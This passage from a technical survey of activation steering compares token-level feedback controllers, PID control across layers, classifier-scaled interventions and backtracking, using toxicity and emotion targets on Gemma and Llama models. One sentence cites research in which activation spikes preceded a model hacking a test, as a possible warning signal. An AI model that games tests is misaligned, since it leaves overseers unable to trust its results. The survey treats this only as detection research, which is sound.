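Eshraghi and colleagues tested the controller on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using it to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. All the gates they compared used the same vector, strength and share of steered tokens, so only the choice of tokens differed. The controller and a simpler, memoryless gate that steers the least aligned tokens shifted behaviour more than the other gates in all six combinations of model and target. On the emotion targets, the controller steered about half of the tokens and achieved 89–92%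 of the effect of steering every token.

It also raised perplexity only slightly. The table gives Gemma's perplexity on general instructions. The unsteered model scored 23.0, and steering every token raised this to 41.2 for toxicity reduction and 48.6 for fear.

| Gate and target | 20% steered | 50% steered | 80% steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, toxicity | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Controller, toxicity | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
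| No memory, fear | 24.3 | 27.1 | 32.4 |
| Controller, fear | 23.6 | 25.4 | 29.8 |

Even at an 80% budget, both gates did far less damage than steering every token. Lower perplexity did not always mean better answers. In the fear test at a 50% budget, one judge preferred the controller's answers to unsteered ones in 44.6% of comparisons, compared with 46.9% for the gate without memory.

Another experiment tested the controller's parts separately and together, again at a budget of 50%. Steering at a constant probability reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Responding only to the leaky integral reduced it by 0.15, responding only to the current error by 0.21, and responding to both by 0.24. Each figure varied by 0.02–0.03 across only three random seeds, so the benefit of the integral is less certain than the benefit of responding to the current error.

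These answers had at most 64 tokens, and none of the controller's tests went beyond 256. A five-token average can detect a sentence that is going off course, but not a slow decline over thousands of tokens unless the decline also shows up in the current alignment.

Memory may even be a disadvantage for some behaviours. Meek and colleagues saw projections fluctuate sharply just before the model hacked a test, and suspected that a brief spike is a better warning than a raised average. Averaging would dilute such a spike, but a cap corrects it at the token where it occurs.

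### Feedback across layers and by input

Some controllers that appear to deal with accumulation over time work across layers instead. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use the standard PID controller from engineering, which combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

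In this formula, k counts layers, not tokens. The error r(k) is the average difference at layer k between activations on two sets of training prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. The integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers, and the derivative term reduces overshoot. On Gemma 2 2B, the method cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the best similar method without those two terms. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 13.98 to 15.22.

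All the errors come from the training prompts, so the vectors are fixed before generation begins. The model receives the same vectors at every token, whatever it has written so far. The method can stop an effect from fading or overshooting across layers, but it does not respond to accumulation over the course of generation. Meek and colleagues list a different PID design, by Bharadwaj (2025), that applies feedback during generation by resetting the steering strength for each chunk of text based on earlier measurements.

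The method of Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, does respond to the text as the model generates it. At each layer, a classifier estimates how much an activation resembles those from undesired text, and its output w, between 0 and 1, scales the intervention T:

h′ = (1 − w)·h + w·T(h)

If T adds a vector of length 4, a token with w = 0.9 receives a push of 3.6 and a token with w = 0.1 receives a push of 0.4. When lower layers have already corrected an activation, the classifiers in higher layers tend to give it a lower w, so the pushes do not fully accumulate across layers.

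This rule keeps no state from earlier tokens. It can still limit accumulation through the text, because w falls once the model has returned to harmless language. But a toxicity classifier measures only toxicity, so if steering has started a loop of harmless words, w may fall to almost zero while the repetition sustains itself.

### Going back to an earlier token

*Steering When Necessary* (2025), by Gan, Cheng and colleagues, introduces a method that can revise tokens the model has already generated, whereas the rules above affect only later ones. According to Eshraghi and colleagues, the method tracks the model's internal states during generation to decide whether to steer and how strongly. When it detects that steering is needed, it goes back and regenerates the recent tokens.

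Backtracking counters accumulation more directly than a cap or a gate. If the program deletes the last 20 tokens and their cache entries, those tokens can no longer affect later steps through either the text or the stored state. A cap applied at the same point leaves the 20 tokens in the context, where they can lead to further errors.

The program has to go back far enough to remove the first mistake, however. If that mistake came 100 tokens earlier, regenerating the last 20 leaves it in place. Regenerating text also repeats part of the computation, and a detector that raises too many false alarms could make the program rewrite good text repeatedly. In a recurrent network, the state would still reflect the deleted words, so the program would also need to restore a copy of the state saved before the mistake or process the remaining text again from the start.
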